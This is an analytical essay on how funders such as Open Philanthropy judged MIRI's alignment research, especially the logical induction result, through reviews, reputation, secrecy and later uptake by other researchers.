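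By Soares's count, twelve people reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. For 2017, Open Philanthropy mentioned one review. It didn't say how many people it had asked, whether anyone else had replied, or who had suggested the reviewer. Open Philanthropy said it had previously been unable to find a comparable enthusiast. It may have approached many outstanding researchers who were unimpressed, or it may have known hardly any who were interested in safety.

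The number was probably well below 20. Few people worked on risks from advanced AI at the time, and few leading researchers would have agreed to read such a long paper for a funder. Selection therefore probably biased the result less than in the example with 20 readers. But even a small pool is biased, because the people most willing to finish such a paper are those who like how it begins.

The opinions of the funder's four technical advisers also count, and on balance the advisers remained sceptical. It isn't public whether all four had read the finished logical induction paper by then. If they had, the favourable review was one of at least five opinions, and the funder should have given it less weight than if it had been the only one.

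### Praise for the theorem and its relevance to safety

Open Philanthropy linked the review to its earlier difficulty judging the technical quality of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether the reviewer expected logical induction to make AI safer. The reviewer's interest in safety makes it more likely that they considered the question, but they may have admired the theorem for other reasons.

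Dewey's estimate shows how much an endorsement could change. He doubted that MIRI's formalisms would describe early advanced AI systems, and he saw fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect for very promising work. Because of these doubts, he gave the research, once mature, a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did relatively little other alignment research. He then halved this to 10% because he thought training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

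A new advocate directly weakens the complaint that there were so few advocates. It may also slightly weaken the doubt about applicability, since Dewey expected AI researchers to find the theory more interesting if it applied to systems like those of the time. But the endorsement gives no reason to think worse of the rival approach. If the review had raised the 20% to 30%, for instance, halving it again would leave only 15%.

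The reasons for the reviewer's enthusiasm matter too. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI, the idealised agent MIRI hoped to improve on, was a useful source of inspiration for their work. He thought logical uncertainty could plausibly play a similar role, but considered this a much weaker case for the research than MIRI's own. The 2017 reviewer could have been very positive because the paper suggested new ideas for ordinary machine learning, or because they had become convinced that safe AI needs a theory of this kind. The second reason would justify much more funding. The reviewer and the sceptical advisers may not even have disagreed, if the reviewer was praising the mathematics and the advisers were doubting its importance.

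### What outsiders lose when the review is secret

A leading researcher had an understandable reason to stay anonymous. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI's communication style made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on safety, for fear of being associated with the institute. Someone with a reputation to protect might praise MIRI frankly only in private. Such praise may also have been more credible to the funder, because the reviewer couldn't gain public credit from it.

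However, outsiders can't check whether the anonymous reviewer had ties to MIRI or had expertise close to logic and prediction. Nor can they follow the reviewer's later work to see if the enthusiasm lasted. If the reviewer later praised logical induction under their own name, most readers would mistake it for another person's endorsement.

Secrecy about a reviewer's reasoning is harder to justify than secrecy about the reviewer's identity. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science described asking the funder what criteria it had used. It replied that its assessment was "based largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning", but that it had no permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's identity. The philosopher was surprised that a funder which had explained a $500,000 grant at length said so little about one more than seven times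 as large. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher accepted that reviewers are often anonymous but objected to the missing report, which Open Philanthropy could have published without identifying details, as it had done with most of its 2016 reviews.

The philosopher also wanted a panel of experts instead of a single reviewer. Defenders of the grant replied that alignment had no established body of experts to draw on. They also pointed out that the 2016 write-up already contained most of the reasons for supporting MIRI, so the new one only had to cover what had changed. That is partly fair, but the main change was the review, which outsiders could not read.

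The philosopher on the panel answered with the case of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. Wegener was too confident, and many scientists rejected his idea prematurely. But the hypothesis suggested clear lines of research, which experts could have judged without accepting the theory. Similarly, a panel can judge whether a programme is worth pursuing without agreeing that it is right. In MIRI's case, the funder already knew suitable experts from the external reviews of "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper. It could have sent them the finished paper and asked whether the new result met their objections, but it didn't mention doing so.

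The philosopher complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper. A commenter pointed out that part of it had appeared in the proceedings of a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. Its publication there is modest evidence of technical quality from people who were not advising the funder, but it doesn't show that the work is relevant to safety.

The renewal also settled the critic's bet against MIRI. In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, he reported that the winner had chosen MIRI to receive the $1,000. He didn't say he had seen the review. One unpublished opinion had persuaded the funder, and the funder's decision helped to persuade a public sceptic. MIRI also had to match the grant with money from other donors, some of whom may have taken the grant as a good sign. A later funder who treated all these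 people as independent supporters would be counting the same review several times.

### Getting stronger evidence from a reviewer

Open Philanthropy could have made the review more informative without giving up anonymity. Before sending out the paper, it could have listed everyone it planned to ask, and afterwards published how many had agreed and how many were very positive. Outsiders would then have known which row of the table was closest to the truth.

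The reviewer could have answered separate questions about whether the result was correct, whether it was new, how it might reduce the risk from AI, and how likely it was to do so. Other specialists could then have checked the argument in a version of the answers without identifying details. If that version would still have identified the reviewer, the reviewer could have approved a short summary of the reasons.

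A second reader would have helped most. In the illustration, one very positive review raised the funder's estimate from 10% to 31%. A second very positive review would raise it to 64%, while a less positive one would lower it only to 27%. The funder would have to choose both readers in advance and keep each from seeing the other's review. The second review would have cost about half a percent of the grant even at $20,000, which is ten times the most that the Alignment journal expects to pay for one.

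If the first review was very positive only by chance, it would take many more reviews to find out. On the same figures, only about one in ten further readers would be very positive, so one or two lukewarm responses would mean little. Ten lukewarm responses in a row would lower the estimate from 31% to about 7%, below where it was before the first review. The three-year grant gave the funder time to ask ten more people before deciding whether to renew it again.

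## Relying on the researchers' reputation and track record

Open Philanthropy had already counted its good opinion of the people at MIRI in MIRI's favour before the positive review of logical induction in 2017 added to the case. A funder can act on such an opinion before there is any theorem to review. After 2018, Open Philanthropy had to rely more on this opinion because MIRI stopped publishing most of its research.

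"Reputation" can mean several things, which support different conclusions. Researchers who noticed a problem before others did can probably tell which problems matter, but they may still be unable to solve them. If they reason well in conversation, a funder may trust them to catch their own mistakes. If they want the same outcome as the funder, they are less likely to drift towards work that is merely easy to publish. Past technical achievements are the best reason to expect more.

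Open Philanthropy found MIRI's technical achievement hard to judge, but it thought well of MIRI's staff and track record. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey described the staff as thoughtful, very dedicated to the problem and aligned with the funder's values. He also thought they had a good track record in thinking about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could end or permanently ruin humanity's future. His main example was MIRI's detailed public writing on how to give AI the right aims, which began as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention.

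Credit for foresight needs some care, though, because advanced AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, and the main sign that MIRI had been right was that more people had come to share its concern. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with publicising the problem. If MIRI had persuaded some of these people itself, their agreement partly reflected MIRI's persuasiveness.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

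Five years before Dewey's essay, GiveWell, a closely related funder, had reviewed the same institute and did not plan to recommend it. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's argument. The institute hoped to prove that a powerful AI system had safe goals before anyone switched it on. He thought this plan had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked "tool" AI, which would work out the best action and show it to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, instead of carrying it out. Finally, he thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals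 would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

His criticisms of the organisation are more directly relevant to its reputation. He had seen few impressive endorsements of it. The institute's supporters pointed to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either man agreeing with its specific views. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of that year's budget. He also saw no good evidence for its apparent belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational.

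Karnofsky suggested that if the staff reasoned unusually well, they should be able to achieve something outsiders could recognise, such as a commercially useful invention. This is a reasonable way to judge people whose main claims can't be tested, but it assumes that good judgement carries over from one kind of work to another. One commenter applied the same assumption to the institute's failures. It had neglected basic, well-understood advice on running a nonprofit, so the commenter wondered whether it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers partly because it had neglected the basics of AI too. Another asked whether its people might be good at philosophy but worse at practical decisions than someone who had kept a small business going for five years. For a funder of theory, the philosophy matters more, although a theft on that scale would worry any donor.

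Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, mostly agreed with the criticisms of its past management. When he took the job and phoned its advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice before. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's reaction to a draft of the critique as a significant point in the institute's favour, treating a willingness to admit faults as evidence that the faults would shrink.

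MIRI's view of tool AI has held up better than Karnofsky's. A system administrator commented under his critique that automation naturally moves from programs that answer questions to programs that act. The administrator would write a program that gave an answer and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. AI developers later took much the same path, from chatbots to agents that carry out long tasks. This is evidence of MIRI's foresight about AI, but it doesn't show that agent foundations would make such agents safe.

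The estimates of the theory's prospects changed less between 2012 and 2017 than the funding did. Karnofsky gave less than a 10% chance that the institute's central concept would matter, and Dewey later gave about a 10% chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help. These are different claims, but neither man expected the theory to matter. Their opinions of the researchers differed much more. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he saw nothing to suggest the staff were well suited to their task.

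### Why Dewey thought 1% was too low

Dewey disagreed with MIRI about the value of its research, but thought he should give more than a 1% chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his own. He based this on five years of conversations with its researchers, similar reports from people he trusted, and a large amount of online writing.

An invented example shows how much this kind of humility can matter. Suppose the research has a 70% chance of helping if MIRI's view of the problem is right, and a 4% chance if Dewey's is. If *p* is the probability that MIRI's view is right, then

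chance that the research helps = 0.70*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, the answer is about 4.7%. With *p* at 10%, it is 10.6%, of which 7 percentage points come from the possibility that MIRI is right. A funder that sets *p* at 10% is mostly relying on the researchers' judgement, even though it has studied their arguments and found them weak.

Dewey's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Giving someone a 1% chance of being right in a dispute means being nearly certain of one's own judgement, and few people can justify that about machines that don't exist yet. But the people on the other side deserved the same respect. Dewey considered the technical advisers among the best-qualified outsiders to judge MIRI's work, and their scepticism was probably his most important evidence of what AI researchers thought of it. The optimism of MIRI's staff is also less informative than the same optimism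 from someone with no stake in the work, because people seldom join a research institute whose agenda they think is hopeless.

A good reputation can also affect how people judge the work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior researcher's.

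One finance paper can't show how much an author's reputation would sway reviewers in alignment theory. But if reviewers know who wrote a paper, their verdict already partly reflects the author's reputation, and a funder who adds the reputation again counts it twice. MIRI's reputation could have biased reviewers for or against it. Its name impressed some people interested in AI risk, but one of the external reviewers in 2016 had already formed a low opinion of its researchers from other papers.

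### Research that outsiders could not read

In November 2018 Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The policy came with new research directions, in which MIRI wrote software to test its ideas. One aim was to find a new basis for AI systems that would make them easier to understand and align than neural networks trained in the usual way.

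Soares was partly worried about helping people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared two mathematical advances, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if alignment theory is like that, researchers should publish it widely. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If alignment theory is more like this, publishing it could speed up AI generally. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one had.

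He also expected the policy to make research faster. MIRI's researchers had said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to worry about whether an idea was safe to share. And he doubted that outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

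These reasons are plausible, but a group with no important insights could give them too, so the secrecy is almost no evidence about the quality of the work. MIRI acknowledged that donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved support. It thought it could accept this partly because its work was less limited by money than before. Earlier grants had thus helped make the secrecy possible, which left later funders more dependent on trust.

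Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute passed up chances to test itself. The new policy removed more of these chances, since MIRI also expected less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. As a rough guide for outsiders, Soares wrote that people who weren't excited by logical induction or by MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. A funder whose technical advisers doubted the relevance of the older theory therefore had reason to expect little from the new directions.

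MIRI kept working on agent foundations alongside the new directions, and published some of that work. Outsiders knew about the rest mainly from MIRI's own statements. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" in which research had "continued apace". This is weak evidence, because few institutes would give their donors a much worse report.

A funder can still judge a secretive group by its published work and treat any hidden results as a bonus, or it can ask the group for dated milestones. Soares wrote that many at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. MIRI could have given Open Philanthropy a confidential list of those feats and reported each year which ones it had achieved, without revealing how.

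### How funders responded

Open Philanthropy's support grew after the announcement. MIRI (2019) and MIRI's announcement of the 2020 grant give these yearly totals:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's support | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 million | $1.25 million from the 2017 grant and $150,000 for a retraining programme |
| 2019 | About $2.31 million | $1.25 million from the 2017 grant and half of a new $2,112,500 grant |
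| 2020 and 2021 | About $4.38 million a year | The $7,703,750 grant of 2020 and the other half of the 2019 grant |

The 2019 figure leaves out the $540,000 that Open Philanthropy added that November. Support in 2020 and 2021 was about three times the 2018 level and covered roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets, more than Open Philanthropy's usual limit of 50%.

Good Ventures provided most of the 2020 grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists its share as $6,243,750 and dates the award to February, two months before MIRI announced it. The remaining $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and other funders paid that part.

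In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. It used almost the same words in 2020, and did not attribute these increases to approval of the secret research.

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, members read material the grantees had submitted, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, some of which they could choose to save. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes instead of going with the majority, so that individual judgement would still count. For example, if five members wanted to give $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million and $9 million, the grant would be $3 million, more than four of them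 had wanted.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wasn't providing the oversight and vetting it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. It didn't publish the committee's votes or the members' reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether any member had seen the private research. The committee lasted until February 2022.

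The Long-Term Future Fund was more hesitant. It makes grants intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and is connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports a $50,000 grant to MIRI, out of a total of $875,150. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought the best organisations might be so much better than the rest that they deserved large further investments. But he doubted that he could identify them reliably, and worried that too much money could make a group lose focus. He was "confused about the marginal value" of giving MIRI more. The fund gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020.

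The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), another nonprofit, gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019. MIRI expected the same again in 2020 but received half.

Larks, a pseudonymous author who compares AI safety charities for donors every year, wrote in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) that MIRI did mathematical research that academics were unlikely to produce. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but decided not to in 2018 because there was too little public work to judge. Unlike Open Philanthropy, an individual donor couldn't ask for a private briefing. Larks's decision was a fair response to the public information, but it isn't evidence that the hidden work was bad.

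### Several opinions from one small community

By 2020, three organisations had funded MIRI within about a year, but their judgements were not fully independent because the people involved knew one another well. BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, was a former MIRI researcher who had co-written the logical induction paper. He knew MIRI's work better than most donors could, and his ties to MIRI don't make BERI's grants improper, but they do mean that BERI's support partly reflected MIRI's own view of its work.

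The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants to individuals show how people in the same circle can both vouch for researchers and judge their work. Alex Zhu, one of the fund's managers, recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers in AI safety. He said that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot whenever he talked with them. One had co-founded a company with him, and another had a recommendation from a MIRI researcher. MIRI's researchers were to assess the work of all three. If they liked it, a later funder might see a good track record, but much of that record would depend on whether the work suited MIRI's taste.

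Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student, although he thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He was impressed by how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought criticism, but wrote that he probably wouldn't have made the grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted. His explanation lets readers distinguish his own opinion from the ones he relied on; without it, the grant would have looked like another expert's approval of the research.

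Shared trust can save money, because a funder learns quickly who does careful work. But MIRI's supporters, like the advisers of 2016, had often read the same essays, so consulting more of them wouldn't reveal a mistake they all shared.

A funder can check whether a researcher's supporters reached their views independently by asking each of them what they had read or seen for themselves, and what they would have thought if nobody else had given money. Their answers are more useful when they refer to a particular result than when they refer to another funder.

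Past grants can also become part of a reputation. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who had narrowly won a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates with those who had narrowly missed one. Their review scores were nearly the same, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research money, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and his colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better because of what the first grant had helped them achieve. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards.

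MIRI was an established institute, and Open Philanthropy knew why it had made its own earlier grants. Other donors often didn't know those reasons, and they were the most likely to treat a large grant as proof of a thorough investigation, as Open Philanthropy had warned.

### MIRI's later accounts of its research

In 2018 Soares wrote of MIRI's new research directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some at MIRI hoped the work might eventually open a way to attack all the basic alignment problems. In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort.

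This is evidence against relying on the researchers' excitement, because they knew far more about the work than any funder and still misjudged its prospects two years earlier. It also supports the trust that Dewey and others had placed in the researchers' honesty. The researchers had kept the work private, so few outsiders could have contradicted a more flattering account.

The failure is much weaker evidence that the grants were a mistake. Suppose one adviser had given the private research a 10% chance of success and another 1%. Failure was 90% likely by the first estimate and 99% likely by the second, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1. A funder of long shots would need many such outcomes to learn whose estimates to trust. The report was also about the new directions, and MIRI had not given up on agent foundations, the work that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016.

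MIRI also kept most of the technical details secret, so outside researchers couldn't easily tell whether the ideas were wrong or the team had been unable to carry them out. A funder considering a similar proposal would want to know which.

In January 2024 MIRI changed its mission and put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This counts against the hope behind the grants, that the theory would be ready when developers needed it. It doesn't show that MIRI's theorems were unimportant or that its reviewers had been right about them, because MIRI was judging the whole field and the pace of AI progress. The new mission depends mainly on MIRI's ability to see a danger early and persuade others of it, an ability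 Open Philanthropy had been readier to credit than MIRI's technical work.

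## Looking at whether other researchers take up the work

Building on someone else's theory takes up a researcher's own time, so uptake is harder to get than a good opinion. Dewey looked for uptake in 2017, when MIRI's agent foundations agenda had been public for about three years, and counted the lack of uptake against highly reliable agent design.

### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey reasoned that if the research were good basic science, a reasonable number of AI researchers outside MIRI would recognise its quality, even if its style was unlike theirs. They would be even more interested if it applied to the systems they were building. But it had won few strong advocates, even among researchers he considered highly thoughtful about the relevant issues. He concluded that it was less likely to be good basic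 science, and less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017.

Academics may also have taken little interest in MIRI's work because the institute was outside the academic system and its researchers wrote about their work and motives in an unfamiliar way. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the lack of interest, but he had two reasons to think it didn't explain all of it.

Dewey took the 2016 reviews as some evidence that the external reviewers weren't reacting to MIRI's manners or status. He would have expected careless and dismissive reviews if they had been, but most of the reviews described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some praised the theorem-prover paper. He was only moderately confident in this reading because he had had little contact with these reviewers. He was much surer about the technical advisers, whom he knew well.

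His second reason was that researchers had taken up other topics from MIRI. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had published papers on value specification, or giving a system the aims people intend. It had also published on tolerance of human error, particularly corrigibility, which is an AI system's acceptance of correction. Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. If mainstream researchers avoided whatever came from MIRI, they should have avoided these topics too.

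This comparison is stronger than a count of advocates because the same institute promoted both kinds of work. But one topic was also easier to take up. A doctoral student can use standard methods to study how a machine learns people's preferences and publish at the usual conferences, while a student of self-trusting provers has to learn a good deal of logic first. Open Philanthropy had also given Russell's centre about $5.5 million, so it was paying for some of the uptake that Dewey observed.

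A commenter under Dewey's essay suggested that the four technical advisers might share a blind spot, since all of them had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Another commenter replied that Christiano had first pursued MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. His move is better evidence against that approach than the silence of people who never studied the theory, although he remained the adviser most optimistic about MIRI.

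An invented example shows why it matters how many people have looked. Suppose a researcher who studies a theory closely becomes an advocate 50% of the time if the theory is valuable and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the researcher doesn't become one, the likelihood ratio is

0.50 / 0.80 ≈ 0.63

which lowers a funder's estimate that the theory is valuable from 20% to about 14%. Now suppose there is only one chance in five that the researcher ever studies the theory. The chances of advocacy fall to 10% and 4%, and the ratio for silence becomes

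0.90 / 0.96 ≈ 0.94

which lowers the estimate only to 19%. An advocate would still have a ratio of 2.5 in both cases. Obscurity therefore makes missing advocates less informative without weakening the evidence from any who do appear. Dewey was right to rely more on the reviewers and advisers, who had certainly read some of the work, than on the indifference of AI researchers in general.

Dewey also saw uptake as a benefit in itself. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety to come from getting more people to understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. A programme with few supporters did less to achieve this. Although having few advocates made the research look less promising, it also meant that other researchers and funders were likely to neglect the work, so a grant to MIRI could make more difference if the theory turned out to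 matter.

### A theory Dewey trusted without advocates

Dewey offered a counterexample to his own argument. Few professional philosophers had adopted MIRI's decision theory. He still thought it was a major advance, and he blamed its neglect on social dynamics and poor communication.

He treated the two cases differently mainly because of his conversations with the few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory. He also knew of no good objections to it. He gave a little weight to his own assessment, but would have discarded it if the other two reasons had contradicted it. The people who had seriously evaluated the rest of the agenda were mostly lukewarm about it.

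That is a fair reason for the different treatment, though parts of the evidence are weak. The lack of good objections partly reflects how few philosophers read the theory. Dewey also doesn't say how he found the philosophers he talked to, and people who choose to evaluate an obscure theory may be unusually sympathetic to it. His verdict was also about philosophy, and he could think the theory excellent without expecting it to make AI safer.

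Rice and Manheim point to a difference in subject matter, a more specific obstacle than poor communication. Academic decision theorists mostly compare two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, while MIRI worked almost entirely on a new one, functional decision theory. A philosopher who adopted it would have had to leave the debate in which most colleagues were publishing.

Early signs of interest were hard to interpret. The critic who bet against MIRI in 2016 complained that its earlier "blockbuster result" in decision theory had so far underwhelmed. Soares answered that it had stirred up a lot of interest among professional decision theorists at a recent conference in Cambridge, and a Cambridge academic from another field had heard the same. Showing interest at a conference takes little effort, but in this case the wider work also led to a paper with a philosopher.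 "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Ben Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but didn't appear in a journal until 2020, so a funder who counted journal articles when Dewey wrote would have missed it.

### What uptake costs the person who gives it

Other researchers can take up a theory in ways that require very different amounts of effort. The costs below are rough estimates:

| Kind of uptake | Cost to the person who gives it | What it mainly shows |
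|---|---|---|
| Discussion on a blog | Hours or days | The idea is interesting |
| Citation | A sentence | The writer knows of the work |
| Explanation in a survey or course | Days or weeks | The writer understands it and thinks others should know it |
| Extension | Months | It is a good basis for further research |
| Use in a working system | Months, with a risk of visible failure | It solves a practical problem |

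When other researchers extend a theory, that is good evidence of progress, because people rarely spend months on a theory they consider empty. It will be weaker evidence if AI systems cut those months to weeks. An extension is also weak evidence that the theory is relevant to safety, since a mathematician may extend it simply because it is elegant.

Use in a working system would come closest to the test that alignment theory lacked. In a reply under his essay, Dewey suggested AlphaGo as a possible case. AlphaGo has to estimate the results of a search through possible moves that is too large to finish. This is a form of logical uncertainty, so MIRI's theory might help explain how such systems fail. Another commenter compared the result they hoped for to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it" and then check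 a design against them. Temporal logic describes only one aspect of a program, but it prevents a class of mistakes that are otherwise very hard to avoid.

A theory can also influence a system without anyone applying it directly. Vanessa Kosoy, whose unfinished draft was among the results MIRI submitted in 2016, described one way this could happen in the discussion under *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020). Q-learning has been proven to converge on the best strategy, but it is impractical for large problems. The designers of deep Q-learning modelled it on Q-learning, and it is practical but had no such proof. An alignment theorist might similarly prove that an impractical algorithm is safe, then argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough. The claim of resemblance would need checking because no theorem would cover it.

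Even practical use of a theory doesn't show that it makes AI safer. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade, and that "pragmatic" alignment work helped the three leading companies push towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. That is one writer's reading of a disputed history, but companies do have a commercial reason to adopt any method that makes their products work better. A funder interested in safety should find out whether a company adopted a method for that reason.

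### Logical induction after ten years

MIRI expected logical induction to interest academics. Replying to *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, it called the paper a good example of research that was useful in itself and could also start academic collaborations. What has happened since gives some support to that hope.

"Logical Induction" has been slow to reach formal publication. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented part of the result in conference proceedings within a year, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They revised the full paper four times, most recently in December 2020, but in June 2026 MIRI still listed it as a preprint. Such work could be published in a journal. Critch's paper on cooperation between programs with limited computing power, also from 2016, appeared in the *Journal of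 Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Referees may have rejected "Logical Induction", or the researchers may have stopped trying to publish it once everyone interested could read it for free.

The first uptake required little effort. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI pointed readers to a discussion of the paper on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The critic had counted Aaronson as part of MIRI's circle. Soares replied that MIRI was on good terms with him but had never worked with him. A talk at Cambridge also explained Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm and its possible implications for value alignment.

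Theoretical computer scientists had an easy chance to notice the result, because Garrabrant and colleagues posted it in September 2016 to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an archive for the field. In August 2025 it was still the only report there under the keyword "logical uncertainty". That count overstates the neglect, because people who study the problem often use other names for it, but it does suggest that MIRI's name for the subject had not caught on among complexity theorists.

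The most substantial extension in this record is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which carries the approach of logical induction from belief to action. It studies an agent that must make decisions under logical uncertainty. The agent uses hypotheses that recommend actions and predict rewards, and their role is similar to that of the traders in logical induction. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. The paper also proves a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play games against one another.

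Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Abram Demski was at MIRI. Their paper therefore shows that academics thought the approach worth months of their time, but it isn't fully independent of MIRI. It can also be hard to say who counts as an outsider. Demski co-wrote "Inductive Coherence" before he joined MIRI's staff, so a funder in early 2016 could have called him an outside collaborator.

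*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, gives logical induction more qualified support. It presents the theory as a model of reasoning with limited computing power and names two gaps. The theory sets no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a task. Filling those gaps might let developers predict the result of a machine learning experiment without running it. But Critch, one of the theory's inventors, wrote the agenda with David Krueger, so it is better evidence of what the theory still lacked than of how other researchers received it.

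Two more recent works mention logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces it through FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, and the invitation presents logical induction as one way an agent might assign something like probabilities between those two extremes. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites "Logical Induction" along with at least four other papers by people connected with MIRI. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Before counting either work as outside uptake, a funder would have to check who wrote it and, for the second, how much it uses the theorem.

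*Math for AI safety* also cites a collection of open problems by Critch, Michael Dennis and Russell about agents that can read each other's code. Russell's example had helped persuade Dewey that academics preferred MIRI's other topics. Dewey could not have known that Russell would later co-write a paper on a topic much closer to agent foundations. Critch, a former MIRI researcher, may have brought the subject with him. Ideas often spread this way, but the uptake is then less independent of MIRI.

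Researchers can do similar work without having taken up the earlier work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves the existence of a predictor that depends on an oracle whose answers must reflect what the predictor itself would compute. Both this proof and the logical induction algorithm involve finding a fixed point, but fixed-point arguments are common in mathematics. The Alignment Research Center studies how to estimate mathematical quantities without a proof. Its founder, Christiano, had published on that kind of problem two years before logical induction appeared, so his interest in it doesn't show that he adopted MIRI's answer.

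The problem also interested people who weren't worried about AI. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of computable inductive logic, draws on a philosophical literature that includes Ian Hacking's 1967 work on more realistic personal probability and Daniel Garber's 1983 work on logical omniscience. Philosophers who continue this work are a good group to watch because they care about the question, can judge an answer and don't need MIRI's approval.

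Ten years on, logical induction is a known answer to a recognised problem, and at least one partly independent group has developed a closely related theory. This supports the favourable view of it as mathematics, but the case for its value to safety has gained much less. Like the original theorem, the 2023 extension is about what agents do in the long run, and in 2020 *ARCHES* still called for estimates of the computation a reasoner would need.

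### Why a count can be too high or too low

Donors have had trouble deciding which papers to count. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled in 2020 partly to help them assess organisations, covers about 360 formally written items from safety organisations between 2016 and 2020. Its compilers found most items by asking safety organisations for lists and searching existing reviews, so they easily missed researchers outside those organisations. The compilers also warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

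A commenter pointed out that the database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more reliable, but omitted another paper from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, and four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The commenter disclosed an interest, having worked with some of the researchers left out. But the example shows that a donor's comparison of organisations by citations would have depended partly on how the compilers found the papers.

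The commenter also imagined MIRI working on neural network verification (proving facts about how a network behaves) and getting little response. The compilers would probably have included such papers, because MIRI would have explained the connection to advanced AI. Yet they had left out one of the two early academic papers that the commenter credited with starting a busy line of research on the same subject. The compilers agreed that a better database would account for a paper's importance, but said they couldn't judge it because they weren't specialists.

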